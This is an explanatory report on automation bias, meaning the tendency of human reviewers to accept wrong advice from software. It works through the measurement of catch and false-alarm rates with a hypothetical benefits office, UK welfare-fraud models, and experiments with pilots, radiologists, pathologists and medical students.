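# Automation bias and the weakest check in human-reviewed decision systems

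## Human review in automated decisions and the terms needed to measure it

In a human-in-the-loop system, software produces a recommendation or draft that a person must review or approve before it takes effect. Welfare agencies use such systems to look for overpaid benefits, and hospitals use them to read scans. The reviewer's main job is to catch the software's mistakes. But people tend to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of looking for other evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias. A signature on a file does not show whether the reviewer examined it.

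Whether the arrangement works is therefore a matter of measurement, which needs a few terms.

### A benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives records of each claimant's earnings, savings and address from employers, banks and other agencies. A statistical model uses these records to flag claims that look overpaid. A caseworker opens each flagged claim and confirms or rejects the flag. If she confirms it, the office notifies the claimant by letter that the payment will fall.

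Each of these four steps is a stage: a point where material comes in, a person or a program works on it, and a result passes to the next point. Errors can enter at any of them:

- An employer reports the same month's wages twice, so the records are wrong.
- The records are right, but the model flags a seasonal worker because her income jumps about.
- The caseworker misreads a rule.
- The letter states the wrong amount.

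A check, or review step, is any human or automated part of the process meant to detect earlier errors. In this office, the caseworker is the only check. Her ability to detect errors depends on the information she can see. If her screen shows the same doubled wages that went into the model, the flag will look correct to her unless she calls the employer.

Errors in the records can do a great deal of damage. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki*, citing figures from the Guardian, reported that the British tax authority stopped child benefit for 23,794 parents in a drive against fraud, and that 17,048 of them turned out to be entitled to it. One family had never boarded its flight because the child had an epileptic seizure at check-in, but the authority had apparently treated the booking as proof that the family had left. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part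 of anti-fraud drive*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced that British banks will supply another kind of record by flagging accounts whose holders may no longer meet benefit rules, though it added that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing.

The invented office has a fairly close counterpart in the same department. DWP pays advances to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, describes a model that uses claim data to estimate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them.

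In a written answer of 22 October 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department stated that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is consistent with the public record only if "fraud investigation" excludes reviews done before the department pays an advance, which seems to be how the department uses the term.

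### Four rates from 1,000 cases

Suppose the office's model flags 1,000 claims in a month. In 950 of them the claimant really has received too much. The other 50 flags are wrong. The caseworker reviews all 1,000, with this result:

| | Caseworker objects | Caseworker confirms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag is wrong | 40 (caught) | 10 (escape) | 50 |
| Flag is right | 19 (false alarms) | 931 | 950 |
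| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Four rates describe the outcome.

- The **catch rate** is the probability that a check detects an error that reaches it. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The **miss rate** is one minus the catch rate: 10 out of 50, or 20%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the probability that a check flags a correct output as wrong: 19 out of 950, or 2%.
- The **residual error rate** is the share of final decisions that are still wrong after all checks: 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.

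The last figure assumes that a senior colleague settles all 59 objections correctly, so a false alarm only takes up time. If the caseworker's objection is final, the 19 overpayments also continue. The office then makes 29 wrong decisions, a residual error rate of 2.9%, and the caseworker introduced about two thirds of them.

A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. A caseworker who rejected every flag would catch all 50 errors but would also reject every correct flag, so the model would have no effect on decisions.

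The residual error rate also counts every wrong decision equally, regardless of how much harm it does or to whom. Ten claimants losing money they are owed is a different harm from 19 overpayments that continue. Errors that reviewers catch can still delay payments. DWP reports that when its model refers an advance request and the employee then approves it, the money arrives a median of one day later than it would have without the referral.

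The catch rate covers only errors that reach the check. Overpaid claims that the model failed to flag are missing from the table because the caseworker never sees them.

The invented model is also very accurate. In DWP's Targeted Case Review programme, staff re-examine Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. The department is now testing a model to help choose claims for the programme, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Choosing a claim for review does not amount to calling it overpaid, so the other 80% are not errors in the table's sense. If staff began to treat selection as proof of overpayment, about 800 of every 1,000 selected claims would become errors.

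### What the reviewer is there to do

"Human review" covers three quite different jobs.

In the first, no decision takes effect until the reviewer approves it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls this reviewer a gate because the process produces no decision without her contribution. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine, so having a gate does not guarantee that anyone examines the case. DWP's tool for another benefit, Employment and Support Allowance, works this way, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*. Software matches the claimant's medical conditions and registers the claim, and an agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision.

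A reviewer may instead handle only exceptions. The software decides the ordinary cases and sends her the ones that look unusual. Her catch rate may be 80% on the cases she receives, but it is zero on the rest.

The remaining job is monitoring with a power to stop. Letters go out automatically unless a supervisor halts them. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, and they find that an older scale of automation levels passes from gate to switch without marking the change. At level 5 of that scale, the computer acts if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the reviewer is distracted, the letter waits under the approval rule but goes out under the veto rule. A monitor who does not intervene changes no letter, though her presence still has value if she would have stopped a bad one.

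One person can have several of these roles, depending on which decisions are counted as part of the process. The caseworker in the example approves every letter but handles only the exceptions among the office's claims. It is therefore useful to ask which decisions a promise of human review covers. DWP writes of its advances model that "there is always a human intervention and decision", but in the same record it compares payment delays with those of requests "approved automatically", so the promise can only hold for the requests that the model refers.

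The timing of human review also matters. The magazine Big Issue reported that DWP used to suspend Universal Credit payments automatically when its system flagged an account as suspicious, and that it later dropped the policy. A caseworker who opened such a file after the suspension could restore the money, but the claimant would already have gone days or weeks without it.

### Why agreement says little about the catch rate

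The easiest thing to count in any review step is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer confirms what the software proposed. In the table it is 941 out of 1,000, or 94.1%. Suppose an office reports 98%. That could describe any of these:

| Office | Wrong flags per 1,000 | Wrong flags caught | Right flags rejected | Agreement | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
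| B | 50 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 40% |
| C | 50 | 1 | 19 | 98% | 2% |

Office A has good software and a perfect reviewer. In office C, the caseworker opens none of the files and rejects every fiftieth one to look busy.

The algebra shows why the offices look alike. Write *e* for the software's error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

agreement rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

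That is one equation with three unknowns. An independent audit of a sample of flags can estimate *e*, which makes agreement somewhat useful because the catch rate cannot exceed (1 − agreement) ÷ *e*. With 98% agreement and a 5% error rate, reviewers catch at most 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 40%, of the software's errors. High agreement can therefore show that a check is poor if the software's error rate is known, but it cannot show that a check is good.

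Official statistics have this problem. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when the employee goes on to refuse payment, so it treats the reviewer's agreement as proof that the model was right. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's top official said agents had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. That figure doesn't show how many of the 7,000 claimants were honest.

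DWP improves on counting agreement by mixing randomly chosen requests in with the model's referrals, without telling employees which are which or showing them a risk score. Employees find fraud about three times as often in the model's referrals as in the random requests. If they refused every request, the two refusal rates would be equal, so the difference is evidence that they respond to something in the files. It still doesn't give a catch rate, because the ratio also goes up when the model flags an innocent pattern that employees also mistake for fraud.

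The department also uses disagreement to find faults in the model. For some age groups, the model referred requests more often than for claimants aged 35 to 44, but employees confirmed a smaller share of the referrals. DWP concluded that the model was underperforming for those groups and decided to retrain it. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the employees being right.

### Bainbridge's ironies

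Concern about relying on people to check machines is older than machine learning. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

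Taking over an automated plant requires more skill than running it normally, since something has already gone wrong. But skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. Classroom teaching is a poor replacement for practice, because that knowledge grows through practice and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

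A company that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator still asks the operator to judge those decisions. When the computer considers more factors, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A caseworker can likewise sign a decision without examining it.

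In the benefits office, a caseworker who spent ten years assessing claims from the first form onward knows what a seasonal worker's wages look like, but a successor who has only opened flagged files may not. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge supported her argument with other people's studies of operators and pilots, and not all of it applies to offices. The finding that attention to a quiet display fails after about half an hour concerns continuous watching, whereas a caseworker gets one file after another. The loss of practice applies more directly. A retrospective, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same ironies in later case studies, although the technology had become faster and more reliable. Published cases could not show how common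 the ironies were. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes the problem as "Oversight degrades the overseer," and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) extends the point to generative AI, where office workers move from writing text to verifying it.

Bainbridge put no figure on how many errors such an overseer misses, and the 80% in the table above is invented. Anyone who relies on human review needs to measure how well each check works and, because many offices add a second reviewer, an audit or an appeal, how the checks combine.

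## What automation bias is and how it differs from reasonable trust

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias in the 1990s, while studying how pilots use cockpit computers. It is the tendency, in their words, to use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same definition. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The caseworker in the benefits office takes one when she concludes that a claim must be overpaid because the system flagged it, and doesn't open the wage history.

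A person using an automated system makes a commission error if they act on its wrong advice, and an omission error if they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an example of each. In a simulator study that Mosier's team published in 1992, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist who made the same mistake. In the omission example, a pilot on autopilot lets the altitude drift because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

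By 1998 Mosier and her colleagues were using "automation bias" to mean the errors themselves, not the tendency to accept advice unchecked. If a caseworker confirms 1,000 flags without reading them and 50 are wrong, she shows the tendency 1,000 times but makes 50 commission errors. Anyone who counts only errors will miss the tendency as long as the advice is good.

### Students with an imperfect aid

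*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or get them wrong, and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

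Of the six silent events, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 and the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauge or map that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

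The full scores are less alarming. The unaided figure for wrong instructions in the table below is the total minus the other rows.

| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events where the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Over all 100 events in the 1999 study, the aided students outperformed the unaided ones by five events. The claim in the paper's abstract that the unaided group did better holds only for the twelve events on which the aid failed. If each event counts equally and the success rates stay fixed, an aid like this one stops improving overall performance once it fails on about 20% of events.

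The aid helped the students, but they still used it badly. If they had kept their score on the 88 good prompts and matched the unaided group on the other 12, they would have scored about 95 overall. That may not be achievable, since the unaided students had to scan the gauges constantly and the aided ones did not. It is still a better benchmark for bias than the students' actual overall score, because an aid can raise that score even when its users accept most of its mistakes.

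The participants were students earning course credit, and missing a gauge put no one in danger, so the percentages may not carry over to working pilots or caseworkers.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Complacency is an older term than automation bias. NASA's incident-reporting system was already using it in the 1970s, and its definition included the phrase "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state." "Unjustified" is hard to apply because someone has to decide how much monitoring would have been enough.

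*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored gauges for malfunctions. The software caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. When the gauges were their only task, people detected these malfunctions very efficiently, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable.

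An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, details what seems to be one of the two experiments. The 24 participants faced 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of the 16 when its reliability was high and nine when it was low. After the fourth block, people with variable automation detected more than 80% of its failures, while detection under constant automation stayed low. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

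The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because software would handle the gauges, but also required them to supervise the software. A participant who then looked at the gauges less often was partly following instructions, so "complacency" only partly describes her behavior.

Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven. This is hard to explain as sensible rationing of attention, because people doing that would have watched the worse software much more closely. With 24 people spread over four reliability patterns, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that people had stopped adjusting to how the software performed.

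### Attention as the common cause

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process. The operator trusts the system too much, consciously or not, and pays less attention to the information that would expose its mistakes. She may look at the gauges less in a monitoring job, or accept a decision aid's recommendation without opening the data behind it.

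Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping looks safer, so she becomes more likely to skip the next one. The review's term for this is learned carelessness. Her trust in the automation drops sharply after a visible failure and then recovers slowly.

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnoses faults in the system, and the operator can verify a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and history graphs. Each reading stays visible for only ten seconds, so the software can log exactly which ones the operator consulted. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in one earlier study and 75% in another accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not verified it properly. This tendency was stronger among participants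 who had never seen the aid fail in training.

A minority had opened every reading they needed and accepted the wrong diagnosis anyway. From their own second experiment, Manzey and colleagues suggest that commission errors can arise in three ways:

- The operator does not look at all the relevant information.
- She looks, notices the contradiction and discounts it.
- She looks at the contradictory reading without taking it in, which they compare to "looking-but-not-seeing".

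The last of these resembles Bainbridge's point about operators' logs: a record of the pages a caseworker opened cannot show what she took in.

Looking without seeing also fits neither of the categories that Jovchevski and colleagues propose. In weak automation bias, a person fails to consult contrary evidence within easy reach. In strong automation bias, she knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. A person who looked without seeing did consult the evidence but never became aware of it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead say that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. By their definition, the students who missed events the system didn't flag were complacent, whereas Skitka counts those omissions as automation bias. Figures for "automation bias" from different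 papers may therefore measure different behaviour.

Excessive trust, in the sense of overrating the machine, also cannot be the whole explanation. Skitka's students underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who expected more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task was a stronger predictor (a correlation of 0.66).

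Skitka and her colleagues later put more weight on mental effort. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarize their view, believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicts obeying them when all the evidence is easy to reach, but willingness to look for evidence matters more when finding it takes work.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

Nobody can verify everything, and a caseworker who trusts a good system is not necessarily making a mistake. An inequality shows when a check is worth doing. Let *q* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *h* the share of errors the check catches (written *c* in the earlier formula), *L* the loss if a wrong decision goes through, and *k* the cost of checking.

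Without a check, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. With one, she pays *k* and still loses *L* whenever the advice is wrong and she fails to notice, so the expected cost is *k* + *q* × (1 − *h*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper if

*q* × *h* × *L* > *k*

Suppose 1% of flags are wrong, the caseworker would catch 80% of those, correcting a wrong letter costs the office $500, and each check takes $5 worth of her time. The expected gain from checking is 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4, so skipping the check saves the office $1 per case. But if the claimant loses her home and $50,000 because of a wrong letter, the $50,000 alone adds $400 to the expected gain, which is 80 times the cost of the check.

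The caseworker behaves the same way in both calculations. If she is accountable only for the office's $500, she can skip the check without reasoning badly. The office's problem is then her incentives, which teaching her about cognitive bias will not fix.

False alarms raise the cost of each check. If the false-alarm rate is *f* and each wrongful rejection costs *C*, then *q* × *h* × *L* must exceed *k* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *C*. With *f* = 2% and *C* = $50, the increase is about $1.

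*q* should also reflect what the reviewer can see. A 1% average does not apply to a file whose first page shows wages exactly double last month's. If 30% of such flags are wrong, the expected gain from checking is $120 even when counting only the office's own $500, so accepting the flag without checking is no longer reasonable.

Contrary evidence does not always outweigh a flag either. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 flags are wrong, and that a check turns up contrary evidence for 80% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones. That makes 80 wrong flags and 198 right ones, so a flag with evidence against it is still right 71% of the time. Someone who sees the evidence and sides with the computer may therefore be weighing it correctly, although a 29% chance of error would usually justify a closer look. Skitka's students could not justify siding with the computer in this way, because they knew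 that the gauges were never wrong.

The inequality explains part of what Parasuraman and colleagues found. When participants had no other task, looking at the gauges took almost no effort, and they caught nearly everything. The inequality does not explain why people using software with low but constant reliability watched it no better than people using reliable software. Models of checking effort under workload also assume that *h* rises with the time a reviewer spends.

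### Wrong advice from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong advice from a human misleads people in the same way. They were replying to a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis by Qazi and colleagues, but their objection also applies to the founding experiments. Skitka concluded that automation bias is "something unique to automated decision making contexts," although her comparison group had no aid. A human assistant who called out the gauge readings, and was sometimes silent or wrong, might have produced the same errors.

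Separating the two effects takes an experiment with at least three groups of reviewers. One group gets advice from a computer, another gets identical advice from a colleague, and the third gets none. In an invented example, reviewers misjudge 20% of a set of files without advice, 45% with wrong advice from a colleague, and 50% with the same wrong advice from a computer. The effect of wrong advice in general would then be 25 percentage points, and the added effect of its coming from a computer would be five.

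The experimenters would also have to tell both groups how accurate their adviser had been, and that record would have to be the same for both advisers. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which operators sometimes rate automated systems above other people. If reviewers merely assume that the computer is more accurate, deferring to it more may be reasonable given what they know. Some of the advice should be correct, so that the experimenters can tell whether people follow the computer indiscriminately or are better at spotting its mistakes.

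The objection seems right about the older experiments. They show that an imperfect aid changes which errors people make, but not that a machine is worse in this respect than a person. The error rate that remains after review is the same whoever raised the wrong flags, but the objection affects the choice of remedy. If wrong advice misleads regardless of its source, replacing the model with a junior colleague who screens claims would leave the caseworker just as exposed.

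### Algorithm aversion

People also reject automated advice they ought to follow. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they may discount or override it even though it outperforms human judgment. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and others, treat it as miscalibrated trust in the opposite direction from automation bias. Older research on automation called the refusal to use a superior system "disuse".

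One person can show both tendencies, though not towards the same piece of advice at once. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failure affects people more strongly than a period of reliable service does, so a person could plausibly switch from one tendency to the other. For example, the caseworker might confirm her first 500 flags without reading them, including 25 that are wrong. Then a claimant she had cut off appears in the local newspaper, and over the next 500 flags she rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones but also 95 of the 475 right ones.

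She caught none of the errors in the first half of the period and 80% in the second, when she also rejected 20% of the correct flags. Over the whole period, her catch rate is 40% and her false-alarm rate 10%, which looks like the record of a mediocre but steady reviewer. The office can see the change only if it tracks both rates over time.

### A test for calling an acceptance biased

These distinctions lead to four conditions for calling someone's acceptance of automated advice biased:

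1. Evidence against the advice was within her reach, and she had time to use it.
2. On what she could see, a check was worth its cost, counting the loss to the person affected. If she had already seen the evidence, she gave it less weight than its reliability warranted.
3. Reviewers who do not receive the advice get such cases right more often.
4. Reviewers are less ready to accept the same advice from a person with the same record.

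If the last condition is not met, the acceptance may still be biased, but towards advice in general rather than automated advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an error does not count as automation bias if nothing contradicted the machine, or if an unreasonable workload left no chance to check. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on some targets proposed by Lavender, a military targeting system, during the war in Gaza. If the analysts had no reasonable time to verify a target, they argue, the resulting killings were wrongful use or misuse of the system. This moves the blame from the analyst to whoever set the pace, but it does not make the review better at catching errors.

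Researchers can see how reviewers would have decided without the advice only by looking across a group. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in nine invented cases, each with one genuine prescribing error, and gave them a drug reference throughout. In some cases the software gave correct alerts, in some it gave none, and in others it failed to flag the real error and warned against a safe drug. Students missed the real error 77.8% of the time with the faulty software, but automation bias doesn't explain all of those misses, because they also missed it 49.1% of the time with no alerts. If the faulty software never prevented a mistake, it accounts for about 37% of the misses made with it.

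The result for false warnings is much clearer. Students left out the safe drug in 64.3% of cases with a false warning and in 7.4% of cases without alerts. By the same reasoning, the software accounts for about 88% of the omissions in cases with a false warning.

In the benefits office, the test separates two confirmations that look identical in the records. In one file, the model has flagged a seasonal worker whose wage history shows the same peak every summer. Opening that history costs a few cents, so confirming the flag without checking it is hard to defend. In the other file, the employer has reported the wages twice, and only a phone call would reveal the mistake. If a call costs $15, 1% of such flags are wrong and calling catches 80% of the errors, the call is worth making only when a wrong decision would cost more than $1,875. If the loss would be smaller, a caseworker who confirms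 the flag without calling has made a commission error but has not shown automation bias.

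## How often reviewers accept wrong advice

In published experiments, most of them with doctors or medical students, reviewers caught about 20% to 67% of the wrong recommendations they received. The range is wide partly because the tasks differ. Researchers also measure different things. One trial reports a loss of 14 percentage points and another study reports a bias rate of 7%, neither of which is a catch rate.

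To measure a catch rate, experimenters have to know which recommendations were wrong and look only at those cases. To measure how much harm the advice did, they also need people who judged the same cases without it, and few experiments meet both requirements.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

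A review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by reader experience. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

The figures for wrong suggestions slightly understate how often readers caught the error, because a reader who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category counts as a failure. The very experienced readers caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, but still missed more than half. When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not see this difference.

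The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because it is measured against their score with right advice, which presumably helped them. If they would have scored 60% with no suggestion, for example, wrong advice would have lowered their score by 40 points and right advice would have raised it by 20.

Even the very experienced readers also gave a wrong rating in 17.7% of cases where the suggestion was right. Taken literally, this false-alarm rate is a serious problem for any accurate aid. If an aid made 20 errors in 1,000 images, these readers would correct about nine of them but replace about 173 of the 980 correct suggestions with wrong ratings. Some of those changes might not affect the patient, since a neighbouring category can lead to the same treatment.

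### Missing warnings

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students using faulty software caught 22.2% of the dangerous prescriptions it failed to flag and overrode 35.7% of its false warnings.

Both figures are low considering the instructions. The researchers told the students that alerts had occasionally been wrong and to always double-check them against the drug reference. Having to prescribe eight drugs instead of three made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did an interruption during the task.

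In the simple cases, faulty software raised the rate of missed errors from 45.8% to 79.2%, or 73% more misses. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase "by 33.3%", which is easy to misread because the figure is in percentage points.

With correct alerts, students missed only 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions and left out a safe drug in 5.3% of cases. Counting both kinds of error, they made about 0.57 errors per case without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with faulty ones. If both kinds matter equally, software like this reduces errors overall as long as it fails in fewer than about a third of cases. The equivalent threshold for Skitka's simulated cockpit was 20%.

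A missing warning also affects specialists. In a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the same readers judged the same images both ways, this 32-point drop is much better evidence that the aid caused harm than a comparison between good and bad advice would be.

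Taib's team also tracked the readers' eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers were less likely to fix their gaze on the cancer when the AI had not marked it, and those who did looked for a shorter time. Many of these errors therefore seem to have occurred because readers barely looked at the signs of cancer, rather than because they weighed those signs and sided with the computer.

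### Averages that mix good and bad advice

Some well-known results are averages over all cases, including those where the advice was fine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

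Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given clean advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with clean advice and 76.1% of the time with planted errors.

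Half the advice in the second group was still good, so the loss on the bad half must have been larger than the average suggests. If the groups did equally well on the three clean cases, and those were no easier than the others, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the three flawed cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). This is not the rate at which physicians caught bad advice, because some of them never saw it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* puts the share of participants who consulted ChatGPT at about 70%. Those who saw the bad advice probably did worse than 62%.

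The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that training does not work, though it is often taken as proof of that. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to automation bias. It also had no group working without AI. The same researchers have since tested a different remedy in Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

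An average can also understate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a particular genetic test.

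In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This is the paper's "automation bias rate" of 7% (38 out of 560). The team notes that it is in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But the 560 estimates include all the cases in which the AI was right and so could not have misled the expert.

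The relevant denominator is the number of times an expert was right and the AI was wrong, which the paper does not give. Suppose the AI put five of the 20 images on the wrong side of the threshold, and the experts had judged 80% of those correctly on their own. That makes 28 × 5 × 0.8 = 112 chances to mislead someone, and 38 out of 112 is 34%. With ten such images, the rate would be 17%, and the reported 7% is compatible with both rates.

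The experts rarely adopted the AI's number outright. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier judgement had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. This is a compromise with the AI, but it still moves her across the 25% line. A log of "accepted" and "rejected" recommendations would not show this influence.

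Moving partway toward an adviser's estimate can be sensible, and on average it helped here. With no time limit, the experts' typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. But wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of the threshold 38 times, while right advice corrected a wrong one only 29 times. The aid therefore apparently did slightly more harm than good at the one point where a decision depended on the estimates. Both results need some caution because nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway, particularly for images near the threshold.

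### An aid that gets worse

Software can become less accurate after it is deployed, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they were told was 96% accurate. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

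Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also their catch rate for that block. Random guessing would have caught 50%, so this rate is less impressive than it looks beside the mammography results.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their final accuracy overall, but their first answers provide a baseline for accuracy without the AI. That unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall. From the second block onward, participants did better than the AI but worse than they had without it.

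Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned it, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own first judgements dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some took the growing disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes.

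In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken. This may have helped participants notice the fault or confused them, so the 58% does not measure the effect of wrong advice alone.

In the first block, the AI got nine of ten recordings right, while its reviewers averaged 8.1. Even if every reviewer missed the AI's one error, they must have rejected almost 10% of its correct answers. If they all caught it, they rejected about 21%. By comparison, the 2% false-alarm rate assumed for the caseworker in the invented benefits office looks optimistic.

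### Accuracy lost and errors caught

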